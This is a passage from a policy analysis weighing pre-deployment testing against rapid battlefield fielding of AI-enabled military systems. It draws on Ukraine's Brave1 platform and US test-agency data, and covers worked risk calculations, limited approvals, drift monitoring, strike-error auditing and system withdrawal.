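The best evidence for fielding systems quickly comes from Ukraine. Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), which graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes Brave1, a government-backed platform where units order equipment directly from manufacturers and receive it in a week or less on average. During the battle for Pokrovsk, a Russian drone unit moved its radio links to frequencies that most Ukrainian jammers did not cover. A Ukrainian unit posted a request on Brave1 and had new jammers within a month. If the jammers had first gone through a two-year test programme, they would probably have covered frequencies the Russians no longer used.

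Combat also produces data that no test range can match. Ukraine counted about 820,000 video-confirmed drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025, and the crews faced real jamming and decoys. Users discovered at the front how badly jamming affected Anduril's Ghost drone.

### The case for testing first

Users can only report the faults they notice. A soldier can see that a drone will not launch, but not that a recogniser has missed half the air-defence vehicles in a valley. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, from fiscal 2015, reported that operational tests frequently found significant problems that earlier development had missed. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* cites the earlier case of the M16 rifles that malfunctioned when American soldiers used them in Vietnam.

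Hegseth used the phrase "85% solution" for bids that miss some of the requirements, such as a drone that flies 85 kilometres when the buyer asked for 100. Such a solution is worth accepting if someone has measured its performance, because the buyer then knows what the troops are giving up. If a recogniser hasn't been tested, the buyer doesn't know how far it falls short and may be getting a 40% solution.

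Independent tests also mean buyers don't have to rely on vendors' assessments. Brave1 is a partial substitute because every buyer can see prices and other units' reviews, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to exaggerate. But reviews miss the same problems that fault reports miss.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into service is self-defeating, because if nobody has worked out where it fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. This is plausible, though they do not measure how often it happens, and automation bias can instead lead operators to trust a model too much.

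The strongest objection is that failures can harm people who had no say in the decision. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the harm from any failures in "Test in Ukraine", a Brave1 programme that lets foreign companies test their weapons there. Sullivan teaches law at West Point but was writing in a personal capacity. Ukraine's elected government chose the programme, and the country gets weapons it needs, but a civilian near the front may still be harmed by a drone's mistake without having agreed to the risk.

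### How much delay testing causes

Older American evidence suggests that tests cause only a minority of programme delays, which limits the time that cutting them could save. DOT&E studied 115 delayed programmes and found problems with the conduct of tests in 26 of them, always alongside another cause. The most common cause was a performance problem that testing had exposed and that would otherwise have reached the unit receiving the system. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) covered 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw over five years. The services named 42, or 9%, in which they had a significant dispute with DOT&E over testing, and only a few of the cases GAO examined had large effects on cost or schedule.

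DOT&E has an interest in that conclusion. Both studies measure delay against a schedule that already includes time for testing, so a programme that spends two planned years on tests does not count as late. They also cover large weapons that predate the current wave of AI, so they offer little help in deciding whether a drone's new software should wait two months for testing.

Earlier testing would reduce the conflict. GAO wants testers to help plan a programme from the start and to test in short rounds that include users' comments, so that they find faults while they are still cheap to fix. It made 13 recommendations in 2026, and the department fully accepted seven.

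Ukraine, often held up as a model for fielding systems quickly, also tests before it buys. Products that win a Brave1 grant go to trials in rear areas, and only promising ones go on to selected army units. According to Columbia SIPA, as few as a quarter of the grant projects reach those units, though some may drop out for lack of money. In *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*, Kohanets describes Occam Industries, a British startup whose European-made systems did well in early tests but were poorly suited to the front. Occam now puts its software on Ukrainian drones.

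In September 2026 Ukraine tested drone AI guidance from seven manufacturers, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot's help. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed.

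Such a test is quick and is the same for every vendor, but three attempts are too few to show much about any one drone. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one with the HX-2's reported 36% hit rate would pass about three times in ten. Six of the seven drones passed, which suggests that most of them hit more often than they miss in the conditions of the test. The ministry's announcement does not mention jamming.

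Quick repair also depends on the vendor. Kohanets reports that Ukrainian manufacturers often update their drones every three months, but that Ukraine's first deputy defence minister could name only one Western company ready to keep up. A buyer that accepts a weak first version because it expects updates should put the vendor's repair times in the contract.

### A worked example

Suppose enemy drones attack a base 50 times a month, and its existing defences stop 10 of the attacks (20%). An AI-guided interceptor could replace those defences. There is a 60% chance that the interceptor is good and would stop 30 attacks a month (60%), and a 40% chance that it is bad and would stop only 5 (10%). A two-month test would show whether it is good or bad.

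If the base fields the interceptor at once, it can expect to stop 20 attacks a month (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5), which is 10 more than now, or 20 more over the two months that a test would have taken. After that, a base that tested first would be using whichever defence is better. A base that skipped the test does just as well if the interceptor is good, but if it is bad, the base stops 5 fewer attacks a month until someone notices. With a 40% chance of a bad interceptor, the expected loss is 2 stops a month, which cancels the early gain after ten months. Testing first therefore stops more attacks on average only if a bad interceptor would go unnoticed for more than 12 months after fielding.

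In general, if *p* is the chance that the system is good, *g* the extra attacks that a good one stops each month, *b* the number that a bad one lets through, *T* the length of the test and *D* the time until someone discovers a bad system, then

expected gain from fielding at once = *pgT* − (1 − *p*)*bD*.

Here that is 24 − 2*D*. Anyone who counts interceptions should notice a bad interceptor within a month or two, because it would stop 5 out of 50 where a good one would stop 30. On these numbers Hegseth is right. The 60% may be a little high, since DOT&E found only 53% of the systems it judged in fiscal 2016–24 to be effective, but using 53% only shortens the break-even time to nine months.

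The base could also field the interceptor while testing it. The base would then discover a bad one within two months, and the expected gain would be at least 20.

Risk to friendly aircraft can reverse the answer. Suppose a bad interceptor also shoots down friendly aircraft, and the commander considers losing one aircraft and its crew as bad as 50 attacks getting through.

| Friendly aircraft lost to a bad interceptor | Expected loss per month, in attacks | Testing first wins if discovery takes more than |
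|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 months |
| One every ten months | 4 | 6 months |
| One every two months | 12 | 2 months |
| One a month | 22 | About 1 month |

In the last row, fielding the interceptor during the test is 20 attacks worse than waiting for the result. The figure of 50 is a moral judgement, and a commander who thinks no number of stopped drones is worth losing a crew would always test first.

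People notice the loss of an aircraft at once, but noticing it does not necessarily prevent the next loss. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 ten days after another battery had shot down the Tornado.

The example also assumes that the test always gives the right answer. If a bad interceptor shoots down one aircraft every two months on average, a two-month test with ordinary air traffic would miss the fault more than a third of the time. Testers would have to send many more friendly aircraft than usual past the interceptor, with its warhead removed or its launches simulated.

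### Approval with limits

A commander can often get much of the benefit of early fielding without most of the risk.

| What the approval limits | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | The interceptor fires only in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | A unit under attack may ignore the limit |
| Units | Five bases out of ten receive it | The other five may go without a good system |
| Time | Approval ends after 90 days or with any new version | Renewal can become a formality |
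| Freedom to act | An officer confirms each shot with a second sensor | It may be too slow against missiles |

If half the attacks pass through the closed airspace, the base can still expect to stop 10 more attacks in the first two months, without endangering aircraft as long as pilots and controllers respect the closure. A recogniser could similarly start as a search aid whose alerts cannot by themselves justify a strike.

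Choosing the five bases at random would also provide a baseline. If the new interceptor stops 15 of 25 attacks and the old defences stop 5 of 25, the enemy's tactics that month are unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups of bases faced the same enemy.

An expiry date on approval makes a system's supporters show that it still works, instead of leaving critics to prove that it has become worse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* calls the decision to field an agent "a continuing act" and recommends expiry conditions and a named owner for any risk the tests could not settle. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional approval the normal route only for deciding whether a frequently updated model is secure enough for a military network. They would not relax the separate check on whether the model works, and would keep it out of targeting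 until its accuracy has been demonstrated against analysts.

Tighter human approval helps only if it applies to each shot, which it did not at the Patriot battery that hit the F/A-18.

### Checks in service

*Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists logs, drift detection and guardrails among the features a fielded AI system should have. Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance.

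A useful log records the software version, the input, the output with its confidence, what the operator did, and the result, if known. Munitions destroy their logs on impact, so they need to transmit a short record beforehand, and the unit has to count any that are lost without sending one.

The log must include failures as well as successes. Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment by sending in video of confirmed hits, so they have much more reason to report hits than misses. Suppose drone A hits 300 targets in 1,000 launches and drone B hits 240 in 400. A ranking by confirmed hits puts A first, although B hits twice as often. Such rankings affect what the army buys, because 80% of drone funding goes to the systems rated most effective using battlefield data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. The ministry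 may well adjust for the number of launches, and it could publish hit rates to show that it does.

Someone outside the unit should also audit a random sample of decisions, without seeing the system's confidence or the operator's verdict. Alerts are fairly easy to audit, but misses are much harder because they are rare among the objects the system did not flag. With 95% recall and one military vehicle per 100 objects, the vehicle recogniser from step one would miss about one vehicle for every 2,000 objects it did not flag. Auditors can save time by concentrating on objects that scored just below the alert threshold. They can also check whether the recogniser finds the force's own vehicles, whose positions are known, although enemy vehicles may look different.

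To detect drift, the unit can compare each week's alerts with the test result. If the test found a precision of 80% and analysts check 200 alerts a week, about 160 should be correct. Chance alone would almost never bring that number below 143, so the unit could use 143 as its limit. The weekly count would fall below the limit in about two weeks out of three if precision dropped to 70%, but in only one week out of 17 if it dropped to 76%. Pooling four weeks of alerts raises the chance of catching the smaller decline to over 40% per check.

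A crossed limit does not prove the software has become worse. If military vehicles become half as common, the same recogniser's precision falls from 80% to about 67% without any fault in the software. The sensible response is to investigate and, if an error could kill someone, to restrict the system in the meantime.

Patriot's record in Ukraine shows how hard real data can be to read, even for a system without machine learning. These figures, from RUSI's *Iskander*, a British think tank's analysis, cover Russian and North Korean ballistic missiles in 2025:

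| Period | Fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 summer attacks, and six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. One good night could therefore make a poor month look better than it was, which may partly explain why performance seems to double and then halve. Many of the missiles were also aimed at places that no Patriot battery defended. RUSI still sees a downward trend at defended sites since 2024. It considers steeper trajectories and better decoys plausible causes but does not settle on either. A Ukrainian defence attaché told Janes that Russian upgrades had reduced interceptions and that Patriot's manufacturers were working with Ukraine on a response.

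Users notice some faults that don't show up in the numbers, so reporting a fault has to be quick and free of blame. Reports should go to the vendor and to every unit using the same version. Brave1 sends specialists to the front to ask soldiers what works and what doesn't, which probably brings in complaints that a form would not.

The approval should also list the events that require a new test: a new software version, a new sensor, a new region, a new enemy technique, drift beyond the set limit, and any harm to friendly forces or civilians. Otherwise officers have to decide after each event whether to retest, and they will tend to decide against it when they need the system most.

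### What a strike conceals

Checks on a system in service work best when the result is visible. Defenders can see whether they stopped a missile, and a drone's camera usually shows whether the drone reached the truck it was aimed at. It is harder to confirm that the truck belonged to the enemy, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence. If software wrongly marks a man as a militant and a strike kills him, the people best able to correct the record may have died with him. Investigators often cannot visit the site and may rely on the same intelligence that led to the strike.

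Sullivan adds that analysts tend to see what they expect and that their institutions reward reports of success. Military researchers attributed about half of the civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. These incidents predate today's AI, so people make such errors without it.

Poor evidence makes error rates look low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, and investigators get reliable information about a random 200. They find about 20 errors. If the force counts the 800 strikes it knows little about as correct, it reports an error rate of about 2%. Dividing the 20 errors by the 200 strikes with reliable information gives the correct rate, 10%. In practice, the strikes with reliable information are rarely a random sample, because outsiders learn most about strikes on cities and famous buildings. Forces could choose a random sample in advance and investigate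 it thoroughly, using images taken afterwards, local witnesses and reports from aid organisations.

This weakens the case for learning in combat. Combat is an excellent test of whether a drone survives jamming, but a poor test of whether software picks lawful targets. The 12-month break-even in the worked example seemed long because a base can count drones. With a system like Lavender, a year could easily pass before anyone established the error rate, and the calculation should also include the harm to civilians. Such a system needs an independent test before operational use, even if a guidance module for drones can reasonably get most of its testing at the front.

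### Who gains from a weak system

Everyone can see the delay when an official holds back a good system for two months, but an official who fields a bad targeting system may never hear about its errors. Current American policy adds to this imbalance. Hegseth announced scorecards that mainly measure how quickly weapons reach troops. Under the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, the AI office ranks projects by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. There are also fewer people whose job is to object, because there are fewer independent testers and a board can waive tests.

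Vendors earn money when a system sells, while Sullivan observes that taxpayers, soldiers and civilians bear most of the consequences if it fails. Secrecy protects everyone involved from the lawsuits and bad publicity that a faulty civilian product would bring. Sullivan attributes the rush to field systems partly to an arms race, in which each side prepares for the worst that its rival might field. That fear has some basis, because a slow force can lose to a fast one, and a rival's weak systems are as hard to see from outside as one's own.

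Hegseth's reforms contain some counterweights. The officials who run groups of programmes will stay in their posts longer and face "real consequences" if a mission fails, so more of them should still be in post when faults appear. The scorecards will also track how many weapons are fit to use. They would be more useful if they included the number of serious faults users find after fielding. Buyers could also hold back part of a vendor's payment until the system has met its error-rate target in service.

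### Withdrawing a system

Someone must be able to switch a system off without first persuading the people who bought it. The approval should name that person, who should work for neither the vendor nor the programme office, and should state what evidence would justify returning the system to service. The unit also has to keep its old equipment and remain able to use it. If the base in the example scrapped its existing defences and then found that the new interceptor stops 5 attacks a month, it could not go back to stopping 10.

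There appears to be no public case of a force withdrawing an AI system from operational use because routine monitoring had shown a decline in performance. The closest case is Ukraine's reported pause in orders for the HX-2 drone, but Ukrainian soldiers could still launch the ones they already had. Letting them do so may have been sensible if the alternative was no drone at all.

For a similar reason, Patriot was repaired instead of withdrawn when its performance declined. A battery that stops only one ballistic missile in six is still worth keeping if no other system can stop any.
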